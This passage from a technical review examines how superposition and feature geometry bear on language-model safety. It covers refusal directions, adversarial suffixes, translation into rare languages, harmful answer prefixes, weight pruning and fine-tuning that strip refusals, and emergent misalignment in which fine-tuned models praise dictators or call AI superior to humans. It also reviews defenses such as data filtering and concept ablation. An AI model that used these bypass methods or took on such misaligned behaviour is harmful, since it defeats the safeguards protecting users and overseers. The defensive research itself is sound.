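where $\bar a_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on each set of prompts. Every feature that is more common in harmful prompts contributes to $r$, including features for topics such as weapons or fraud. A harmful prompt on an unusual topic can therefore have a low readout along $r$ simply because it lacks these features, without any interference.

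Later work has found more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or pointing out that a request is incomplete. The cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models phrased their refusals.

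Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found that the 11 kinds of refusal share a core of features, though each kind also has some of its own. This overlap is entanglement, and the obvious explanation is that the refusals have something in common. The interference account requires the refusal direction to overlap with features unrelated to refusing, which these cosines do not measure.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging, and found cones of them. A cone here is the set of all directions formed by adding positive amounts of a few perpendicular basis directions. The models they tested had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, and larger models seemed to support more dimensions.

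They also found that removing one refusal direction weakened another in later layers, even though the two were at right angles. The readout formula counts only overlap within a single layer, so it would not account for this effect. Predicting failures from geometry would require following features through the network as well as measuring the angles between them.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for directions that leave each other unchanged at every layer, and found several that still influence refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, removing more of these directions at once prevented more refusals. An experiment that measures overlap with only one refusal direction may therefore miss part of the mechanism.

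In one of their tests, they searched for strings of tokens that would suppress one of the independent directions when added to a harmful request. The strings greatly reduced the direction's readout and got past the refusal 36% of the time. Actual text can therefore affect at least some of the refusal directions identified geometrically, but the test doesn't show which features the strings activated.

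### Adversarial suffixes

Adversarial suffixes are strings found by automated search, and they usually look like nonsense. They are a natural place to look for interference because adding one leaves the harmful request itself unchanged.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models to study what predicts whether a suffix made for one request also works on another. Suffixes worked better on requests whose refusal readout was already low, and the most effective suffixes lowered the readout the most. How far a suffix moved the activations at right angles to the refusal direction mattered less, and its importance varied between models. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in transfer.

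These results fit the interference account, but they fit others as well. If we treat the refusal direction as the direction of a single feature $j$, and write $a'$ for activations with the suffix, the push is

$$(a_j - a_j') + \sum_{i \neq j} (a_i - a_i')(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the fall in the refusal feature's own activation, and the second is the change in interference. The interference account requires the second term to make up most of the total, but Ball and colleagues measured only the total. A suffix that obscured what the user wanted could produce the same total by lowering the feature's own activation.

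Interference from many features should cause a large movement at right angles to the refusal direction. In the earlier example, fifty features with cosines of −0.1 lowered the refusal readout by 1. If the features' directions are otherwise unrelated, together they also move the activations by about 1.4 at right angles to the refusal direction. But almost any added text causes some movement at right angles, so finding it is only weak evidence of interference.

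Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama. Similar geometry can't explain this difference by itself, because Llama's arrangement of features resembles Qwen's as much as Qwen's resembles Llama's. A likely reason is that Qwen was easier to jailbreak in general, so weaker attacks were enough.

No one appears to have directly tested attack geometry on refusal in a language model. Such a test would use the feature directions to calculate which mixture of features lowers the refusal readout most, and then check whether successful prompts activate that mixture. Ball and colleagues come closest, but they did not measure overlap between features.

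### Refusals in other languages

Models often refuse a harmful request in one language but answer it when it is translated into another, which changes its wording but not its intent. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured this gap in three open models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in rare ones, such as Khmer and Yoruba. The gap was largest in Qwen 2.5, where refusals fell from 85.6% to 28.8%.

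Aziz and colleagues estimated one direction from ten common languages and used it to score prompts in the others. The scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, even in many languages where the model rarely refused. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower in rare languages, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses.

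Interference could shift the refusal scores of all prompts in an unusual language. For example, if features for writing in Khmer have small negative cosines with the refusal direction, every Khmer prompt would lose roughly the same amount from its score, and the gap between harmful and harmless prompts would stay about the same. If the model instead recognizes harm less strongly in Khmer, the scores of harmful prompts should fall more than those of harmless ones.

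*Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) works out the algebra of such shifts and uses it to separate faults in the readout from faults in the representation. Its tests use synthetic data and one sentence encoder, a model that represents the meaning of sentences but does not refuse requests.

A second set of measurements is harder to explain with a constant shift. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they subtracted the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones, giving a vector $r_\ell$. They then calculated how much of the English refusal direction $r_{\text{en}}$ it retained:

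$$\frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

If features of the language lowered every readout by the same amount, the subtraction would cancel their effect and leave this ratio unchanged. But the ratio was below 10% in 11 of the 12 reported combinations of model and language, and negative in six of them for literal translations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The loss must therefore come from something that affects harmful and harmless prompts differently, such as a weaker refusal feature or a signal that lies along another direction.

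It is less clear that the models fully understood the prompts. Oppong and colleagues report cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 as evidence that meaning was preserved, but they compared literal translations with culturally adapted versions in the same language, not with English. The models often repeated themselves or produced corrupted text, especially in Amharic, whose words they split into many small tokens. But in at least one case, a model clearly understood a harmful request and answered it coherently in Swahili. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

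The two studies also disagree about how much of the signal remains. Both tested Qwen 2.5 and Llama models on Swahili and Amharic, but Aziz and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts usually stayed well separated. Their measure ignores the size of the signal, which may partly explain the disagreement. A difference that has shrunk to a tenth of its size can still separate two groups if the scores within each group vary little. This can't explain the negative values, though, which may depend on the choice of layer and prompts, or on using only English to estimate the direction.

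Recognizing harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared English with several Indian languages in one multilingual model and found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was nearly the same in every language, with a cosine of about 0.9 between English and the others. This direction was almost at right angles to the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, and that change happens mostly in later layers. A model can therefore recognize harm about equally well in two languages and still refuse in only one of them.

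Aziz and colleagues tested whether restoring the signal restores the refusal. They trained a small classifier to detect harmful prompts and add the missing direction, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language. Refusals of harmful requests rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones averaged 12.7%. In Gemma, most of the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed. In Qwen, about two thirds were prompts that the classifier had caught but the model answered even with the direction added. The added amount may have been too small for these prompts, or the problem may lie in a later step.

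Refusal directions carry over between some languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed a direction estimated from English while models answered harmful prompts in other languages, and also tried directions estimated from three other languages. They concluded that the refusal direction is universal across safety-aligned languages, but only one language in their dataset, Yoruba, is truly low-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and found that transfer depends on how well safety training has worked in the source language. Transfer between two languages was also stronger one way than the other. Geometric similarity alone can't explain that asymmetry, because the cosine between two refusal directions is the same in either order.

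### Prompts that safety training did not cover

The simplest rival explanation is that the model never learned to refuse these prompts because safety training did not cover prompts of that kind. Refusals should then fail where the training data has gaps. Failures caused by interference should instead depend on the angles between features, and could occur on kinds of prompt that the training covered well.

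Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using small language models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on. Whether the input was safe depended only on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training taught the models to give an empty answer to unsafe combinations. Some task symbols never appeared in safety training, although each specified the same task as one that did. These missing symbols represented requests in a language that safety training had not covered.

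Safety training made small changes to the weights that blocked the processing of unsafe inputs. Inputs that got past this block had activations similar to those of safe inputs, so the changes had little effect on them. Jain and colleagues ran similar analyses on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to support these findings. The experiment with the artificial language shows that a gap in training can be enough to cause failures. But it controlled which inputs the training covered, not how much features overlapped, so it doesn't rule out interference as an additional cause.

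The language gap fits this explanation well, because a model could learn to recognize harm in many languages during pretraining but learn to refuse only in those that safety training covered. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety training in widely used languages did not reliably carry over to other languages without some examples in them. A coverage gap would produce this result, but extra training could also fix a failure caused by interference, by raising the refusal readout or moving the features apart.

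### The first few tokens of a response

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation, arguing that safety training mainly changes how a response begins. Llama 2 7B Chat started its answer to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its predictions on harmful answers differed from those of the version without safety training much more at the first few tokens than at later ones.

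The untrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, the chat model often continued a harmful answer once the first few tokens were in place. This explanation therefore predicts that the same request can be safe at the first token and unsafe a few tokens later. Interference from the prompt doesn't predict this, although the words already in the answer could also cause interference.

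Qi and colleagues then trained the chat model on 256 examples in which the answer often starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded before and after this training. Where there are two figures, they come from two sets of harmful requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
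| Answer begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Unusual settings for choosing tokens | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The training made adversarial suffixes less effective even though it included none. This supports the view that many suffixes work by changing the opening of the answer, and attackers usually search for suffixes that do this. It doesn't explain how a string of nonsense changes the opening, and interference could be part of the explanation. Nearly a fifth of the suffix attacks still succeeded, so a shallow refusal is probably not the only weakness they exploit.

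The same idea applies to later fine-tuning. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test requests. When they limited how much fine-tuning could change its predictions for the first five tokens, the rate was 4.6%.

Later methods extend safety training's effect further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as standard DPO. The difference persisted well beyond the opening tokens, and the models were more resistant to attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer.

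*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model can keep recognizing harm while it writes a harmful answer. Its experiments insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through the answer. A probe at those tokens could tell harmful answers from harmless ones more easily as the answers got longer. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens. Interference from the features of the text might hide the signal there, or the model may have learned to assess a request mainly when it starts to reply.

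## Can training on one subject strengthen harmful features that lie close to it?

Fine-tuning can undo post-trained behaviour even if every later prompt is ordinary. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. None of the examples mentioned the flaws. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48.

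This emergent misalignment goes beyond the loss of refusals that can follow even harmless fine-tuning, because the model gives harmful answers to people who did not ask for anything harmful.

One explanation, based on superposition, is that training on insecure code could also strengthen harmful features whose directions overlap with the direction for insecure code. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) develop this idea and test it in language models in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. Their evidence is mostly correlational because they measured the overlap but did not change it.

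### Gradient spillover

Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a target feature by moving the activations $h$ along its direction:

$$\Delta h \approx \alpha\, d_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the movement. The readout of any other feature $j$, whose direction is $d_j$, then changes by

$$\Delta f_j \approx \alpha\,(d_j \cdot d_{\text{target}})$$

Minegishi and colleagues use the term gradient spillover for cases where training that strengthens one feature also strengthens features close to it. In Gemma-2 2B, toxic features had an average cosine similarity of 0.209 with insecure-code features and 0.047 with secure-code features. So if training moves the activations by 1 along a code feature's direction, a toxic feature's readout rises on average by about 0.21 for insecure code and 0.05 for secure code.

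The derivation describes the activations on the training examples. It doesn't explain why the change would carry over to a user who says they are bored. To see what that requires, take a single linear layer, $h = Wx$. The smallest change to $W$ that moves $h$ by $\alpha\, d_{\text{target}}$ on a training input $x$ also affects any other input $x'$, where it changes the readout of feature $j$ by

$$\alpha\,(d_j \cdot d_{\text{target}})\,\frac{x \cdot x'}{x \cdot x}$$

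The spillover therefore affects a new prompt only to the extent that the model represents it similarly to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this sort in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and scored the harmfulness of the models' answers to 822 prompts. The further a prompt was from the training data in the original model's activations, the less harmful the answer was after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

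This result supports the last factor in the formula but not the overlap between features. Any harmful direction that training strengthens, whether or not features overlap, would have more effect on prompts that resemble the training data.

### Similarity and misalignment in five models

Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Gemma-2, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. In a typical insecure example, the code gives every user of a computer full access to a file. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They then asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below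 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

They used published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the features. They followed each code sample with a request to classify it as secure or insecure and, for each label, selected the 100 SAE features whose activations correlated best with it. They selected 100 toxic features in a similar way, from texts with very high or very low toxicity scores. They then averaged the highest cosine similarities between the features in each code group and the toxic features.

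| Model | Secure-code similarity to toxic features | Insecure-code similarity to toxic features | Misaligned outputs after secure code | Misaligned outputs after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

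None of the models gave a misaligned answer before fine-tuning. In all five, the insecure-code features were closer to the toxic features than the secure-code features were, and fine-tuning on insecure code produced more misaligned outputs. Within the Gemma family, both similarity and misalignment fell as the models got larger.

In the three models that Minegishi and colleagues examined layer by layer, the difference in similarity appeared at virtually every layer and was largest in the early ones. They also followed Gemma-2 2B through training. Its activations on the eight questions quickly became more similar to the insecure-code and toxic features, but not to the secure-code features, and the number of misaligned outputs rose over the same period. This timing fits gradient spillover, but toxic features should become more active in a model that is becoming misaligned for any reason.

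The relationship does not hold across model families. Llama has by far the highest similarity but only 35 misaligned outputs, while gpt-oss has one of the lowest similarities but 81 misaligned outputs. The rank correlation between similarity and misalignment across the five models is only 0.3. Differences in the SAEs' number of features and construction may partly explain this. But if cosines from different SAEs aren't comparable, the evidence across models is limited to three sizes of Gemma.

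Gradient spillover also does not explain why training on secure code produced 56 misaligned outputs, more than half as many as training on insecure code. At a cosine of 0.047, the secure-code features are no closer to the toxic features than we would expect by chance. In Gemma-2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space, the closest of 100 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.05 with a given feature.

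Bad advice produced much more misalignment than insecure code. The next table gives the similarities for Gemma-2 2B and the number of misaligned outputs for all three Gemma models.

| Training data | Similarity to toxic features (2B) | Misaligned outputs (2B) | Misaligned outputs (9B) | Misaligned outputs (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.209 | 97 | 63 | 6 |
| Bad health advice | 0.254 | 297 | 546 | 22 |
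| Bad career advice | 0.270 | 419 | 503 | 14 |
| Bad legal advice | 0.280 | 347 | 538 | 28 |

In the 2B model, the features for bad advice are closer to the toxic features than the features for insecure code are, and they are associated with more misalignment. But the similarity is at most a third higher, while the number of misaligned outputs is at least three times as high. The 9B model is also more misaligned than the 2B model on all three kinds of advice, although it is less misaligned on code. Size therefore protects against emergent misalignment less consistently than the results for code suggest.

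A defender of the account could reasonably reply that $\alpha$ varies, because training may move the activations further in one model or on one dataset than on another, and that the number of misaligned outputs need not rise in proportion to a readout. If so, similarity alone can't predict how misaligned a model will become.

Measurements of misalignment are also uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. It also found that response length largely explained why models seemed to recover almost immediately when trained on good examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same outputs.

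### Filtering the training data

Minegishi and colleagues also tested whether similarity can identify the training examples that cause the damage. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half whose activations were most similar to toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. They compared this with removing a random half and with filtering based on another language model's ratings of how dangerous each example was. They also measured perplexity on insecure code, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

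| Training data | Misaligned outputs | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 87 | 1.7045 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.7657 |
| Filtered by a language model | 59 | 1.8195 |
| Half most similar to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.7601 |

Filtering by similarity reduced misaligned outputs by 34.5%. In Gemma-2 9B, it reduced them from 62 to 27, compared with 53 after random removal. The 2B model still produced 57 after filtering, about as many as after training on secure code, so the filter removed nearly all the additional misalignment.

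The filtered model had about the same perplexity on insecure code as the model trained on a random half of the data, so it had probably seen a similar amount of insecure code. This suggests that the filter did not work simply by discarding most of that code. Its result differed from the language-model filter's by only two outputs, which is too few to matter.

This is the strongest result in the study because it comes from changing the training data and observing the effect. It shows that similarity to toxic features helps to identify harmful examples, but not that overlapping directions make them harmful. An example might be similar to toxic features because it is more obviously malicious, in which case removing it would help under almost any explanation of the harm.

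### Crowding or shared meaning

The spillover formula applies to any two directions that are not at right angles, whether or not the network has more features than dimensions. Spillover, if it occurs, may therefore be unrelated to superposition.

In toy networks, features that often appear together end up in neighbouring directions. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that insecure code often appears alongside abusive language in online forums, so a model short of dimensions would place the two close together. But a model with plenty of dimensions might also use similar directions for insecure code and abuse because people disapprove of both, in which case the features would be entangled without superposition.

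The feature selection method makes shared meaning a serious possibility. The prompt asked the model to judge the code, so some of the selected features may represent an unfavourable verdict rather than anything specific to insecure code. The same feature could also appear on both the insecure-code and toxic lists, since the paper describes no step to prevent this. A shared feature has a cosine of 1 with itself. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code features were also on the toxic list, and the other 83 had the same average similarity as secure-code features, the overall average would be 0.209, the reported figure. This doesn't show that the lists overlapped, but a small number of shared features could produce the whole difference without any crowding.

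The toxic features may also be the wrong ones to measure. The words they promoted most strongly were mainly swear words and insults, whereas typical misaligned answers suggested starting a cult or described AI as superior to humans. Features for malicious intent would match this behaviour better.

A causal test would change how much the features overlap while keeping the training data the same, then measure whether misalignment changes. Minegishi and colleagues suggest this for future work.

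### Persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the features for malicious characters because those features make the bad answers more likely. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the misalignment spreads.

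Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They tested 1,000 of these by adding each feature's direction to the activations, and examined the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm or satire.

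These experiments show that persona features can control the behaviour, but not why fine-tuning strengthens them. A slight extension of the spillover formula separates the two explanations. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the activations along both the target direction and a persona direction:

$$\Delta h \approx \alpha\, d_{\text{target}} + \beta\, d_{\text{persona}}$$

The readout of the persona feature then changes by

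$$\alpha\,(d_{\text{persona}} \cdot d_{\text{target}}) + \beta$$

The first term is spillover, a by-product of strengthening the target feature. The second is a direct effect: the persona itself reduces the training error, so this term would remain even if the two directions were at right angles. Similarity measurements, such as those of Minegishi and colleagues, give no information about the size of $\beta$.

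A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports a direct effect of training on harmful features, rather than spillover from features for insecure code. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. If the overlap between insecure code and harmful features were responsible, the same code should have caused similar damage. The persona account explains the difference, since someone who writes flawed code at a teacher's request need not be malicious. Gradient spillover could still explain it if the original examples also strengthened another feature, such as one for deceiving the user, that the educational version did not.

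Nadaf did not see the same difference in Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model from Alibaba. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, when insecure code moved the model slightly more towards misaligned answers.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared two ways of training the same model on the same insecure code. LoRA made 3.4% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers misaligned, while full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, made 0.3% misaligned. The original model's geometry was identical in both cases, so it can't explain the difference by itself. With LoRA, misalignment also fell from 10.4% to 1.3% as the matrices it adds could make more complex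 changes.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a persona is a shortcut when training can make only limited changes, whereas full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn insecure coding separately. To test this, they measured how much the persona direction helped reduce the training error on four datasets. The datasets ranked in the same order on this measure as they did on the amount of misalignment they caused, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This supports a direct effect, but only for one family of models, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made about 22% of answers misaligned.

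### A shared direction and an easier general solution

Persona features might all contribute to a single misalignment direction. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who subtracted average activations to estimate misalignment directions in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

In Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, Li and colleagues found that the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. In a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Hunter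 also reports separate clusters of misalignment directions in Llama 3.1 8B, but the draft is inconsistent about how much the clusters share.

If training on insecure code and training on medical advice both strengthen the same harmful features, their misalignment directions should overlap. The near-zero cosine between them therefore counts against both a simple version of gradient spillover and a single shared direction. However, Nadaf compared how one model represented reckless and cautious speakers before any harmful fine-tuning, and found that code shared a set of directions with other subjects. Models may start with a common representation of bad characters and then use different parts of it after different training.

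In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn either to give bad advice on one subject or to behave badly in general, and that the general solution is easier to learn. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Soligo and colleagues' evidence shows that the general solution is more efficient and more stable. The narrow solution also tends not to last. Extra training terms can confine misalignment to one subject, but *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that the misalignment spreads after a little further training without those terms.

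Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution by trying different learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice. None clearly improved behaviour on other subjects at a similar training error. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to learn, though they tried only a limited set of schedules.

Persona features could explain why a general solution is easier, and so could superposition. If the directions for bad medical advice and general harmfulness overlap, strengthening one without the other requires additional changes to cancel the effect of the overlap. But a general rule can also be easier because it is simpler than a rule with exceptions, regardless of whether the directions overlap.

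### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning and stops removing them once training ends. Drake and Eberstadt report that it reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. Because the method intervenes during training, this is causal evidence that those directions help misalignment develop.

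It does not favour persona features over gradient spillover, however. Removing a harmful direction $d_j$ multiplies the activations by $P = I - d_j d_j^\top$, and the training signal passes back through the same matrix. The movement along the target direction becomes $\alpha P d_{\text{target}}$, and its effect on the harmful feature is

$$\alpha\,(d_j \cdot P d_{\text{target}}) = 0$$

The method removes the spillover and any direct training signal along $d_j$, so both accounts predict that it should work. Its success supports the broader claim that a few directions carry much of the misalignment, but doesn't show why training strengthens them.

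Nadaf obtained an even larger effect by removing a persona subspace, a set of directions estimated before any harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, so the result is weak evidence that broad misalignment can be separated from the narrow task.

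In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) selected SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B that could cause and reverse misalignment, and penalized fine-tuning whenever it moved those features in the harmful direction. Across six subjects, this reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. With much longer training, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

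If harmful features help with the narrow task, training would tend to favour another route when one is blocked. Gradient spillover could also bring misalignment back, because the penalty covers only some of the features that overlap with the target. Nadaf interprets the return as a result of superposition but acknowledges that this is a personal synthesis, not a finding of *BLOCK-EM*.

Drake and Eberstadt found stronger evidence that training counteracts such interventions. They pushed Qwen2.5-7B's activations away from the persona direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, then stopped pushing and tested the model. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, whereas pushing along random directions did not increase them. The model had apparently learned to compensate, as it would if the persona helped to reduce the training error. If the persona were only a by-product of overlap,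 there would be no such reason for training to restore it. But the persona direction may also help the model predict text in general, in which case training would restore it even if it didn't help the model learn the bad medical advice.

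## Are safety behaviours stored apart from everything else the model does?

Developers often fine-tune a chat model on harmless data, such as maths problems, and find that it then refuses fewer harmful requests. If the weights that produce refusals did nothing else, developers could freeze them during training. But if the same weights also help with maths, training on maths will also change refusals, and freezing those weights will make maths harder to learn.

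Two studies of language models seem to disagree about whether safety behaviours are stored separately from other behaviours. One isolated a small part of the weights that matters mainly for safety, while the other found no part that is used only for safety. Neither tests superposition directly, because both deal mostly with weights and superposition concerns feature directions in the activations.

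### A small region that breaks safety

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for safety-critical regions in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. A region is either a set of individual weights or a set of ranks. A rank is one of the simple matrices that sum to a weight matrix, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction.

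They scored each weight by

$$I_{ij} = \left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

which estimates how much the model's prediction error $L$ would change if the weight were zero. They calculated one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on answers to ordinary instructions. The safety-critical region consists of weights that score high on refusals, minus those that also score high on ordinary answers. For ranks, they kept only the part of the refusal directions at right angles to the directions that matter most for ordinary answers.

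Removing less than 3% of the weights in the 7B model raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.50. Guessing would score about 0.375, so a fall to 0.50 is a considerable loss. Removing ranks instead of individual weights separated safety from accuracy more clearly. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, could leave accuracy at 0.58 while the model failed to refuse 71% of plain harmful requests and over 90% under two kinds of attack.

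When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction step and removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, whether or not ordinary answers also needed them, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing just the most important rank for refusals reduced it to 0.38. Both figures are close to chance. The weights that matter most for refusals are therefore also essential for everything else, and the 3% is what remains after setting the shared weights aside. Removing that 3% is enough to break safety, but it does not contain the whole safety mechanism.

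Wei and colleagues then froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the 7B model on ordinary instructions. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests afterwards.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 training examples | 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

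Freezing weights helped only when the training was very short. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. Freezing a layer's weights $W$ also does not fix its output $Wx$, because training can still change the input $x$ through earlier layers.

### A subspace that serves safety and maths alike

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the $k$ directions that accounted for most of the change. Their candidate safety subspace is the set of all directions that can be formed by combining these $k$ directions. If the $k$ directions are the columns of $U_k$, the matrix $P_k = U_k U_k^\top$ keeps the part of any later weight update that lies in the subspace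 and discards the rest.

The aligned models were fine-tuned on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the maths update. It contained about the same share of both, and no more than a random subspace of the same size would. However, the part inside the subspace had a stronger effect on behaviour. The table shows Llama 2 7B's maths accuracy after training on maths and its harmfulness, scored from 1 to 5, after training on harmful examples.

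| Part of the update kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Half of the directions, those most changed by alignment | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| Half of the directions, chosen at random | 0.25 | 2.15 |
| All | 0.30 | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions along which any update has a large effect. But in this table, choosing them over random directions affected harmfulness much more than maths performance, and the three Qwen models show the same tendency. The subspace may therefore be somewhat specific to safety, though far from exclusive to it.

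Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the safety subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy, so the subspace was not specific enough to serve as a filter for harmful training.

Some other subspace might still belong to safety, so they also compared the main directions of different updates. With $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ holding the main directions of two updates, they measured

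$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

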